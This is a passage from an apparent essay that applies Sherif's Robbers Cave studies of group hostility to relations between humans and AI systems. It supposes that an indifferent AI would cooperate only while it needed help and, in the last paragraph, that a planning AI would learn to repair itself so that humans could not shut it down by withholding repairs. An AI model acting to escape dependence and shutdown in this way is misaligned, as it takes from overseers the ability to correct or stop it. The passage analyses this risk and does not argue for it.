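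Human hostility toward AI systems would also matter, because it might lead people to refuse a good bargain with them or attack systems that would have kept the peace. The evidence that people can become hostile to rivals is much stronger than the evidence that AI systems can.

### A goal that neither could reach alone

Sherif's remedy for hostility between groups was a goal that both wanted and neither could reach alone. Trade between humans and AI systems doesn't quite qualify, because each side wants something different and uses the other to get it. Better candidates would be avoiding a war that would ruin both, or stopping a rogue AI that threatened both people and other AI systems, though the latter relies on a common enemy, an approach Sherif used in 1949 and then gave up.

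Shared goals ended the quarrel at Robbers Cave partly because the boys came to like one another as they worked together. If an AI system had learned the human pattern of group hostility, joint work might affect it similarly. In the simulated town, non-hostile contact with the other group was followed by fewer hostile acts, even though statements about threat continued. Abdurahman and colleagues did not assign this contact at random, so agents who were already calmer may have sought it out.

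Joint work could not reduce hostility in an indifferent AI system, because it would have none. The system would cooperate only as long as it needed help. As the gap in power grew, it could also reach once-shared goals alone, just as the Rattlers would not have needed the Eagles if they had been strong enough to pull the truck themselves.

People could try to keep AI systems dependent on them, for example by making sure that only humans could repair the machines. Sherif's staff did something similar with the incomplete tents at Cedar Lake, and the boys swapped parts. An AI system that planned ahead would notice that whoever controlled its repairs could eventually shut it down by withholding them, so it would have reason to learn to do the repairs itself.
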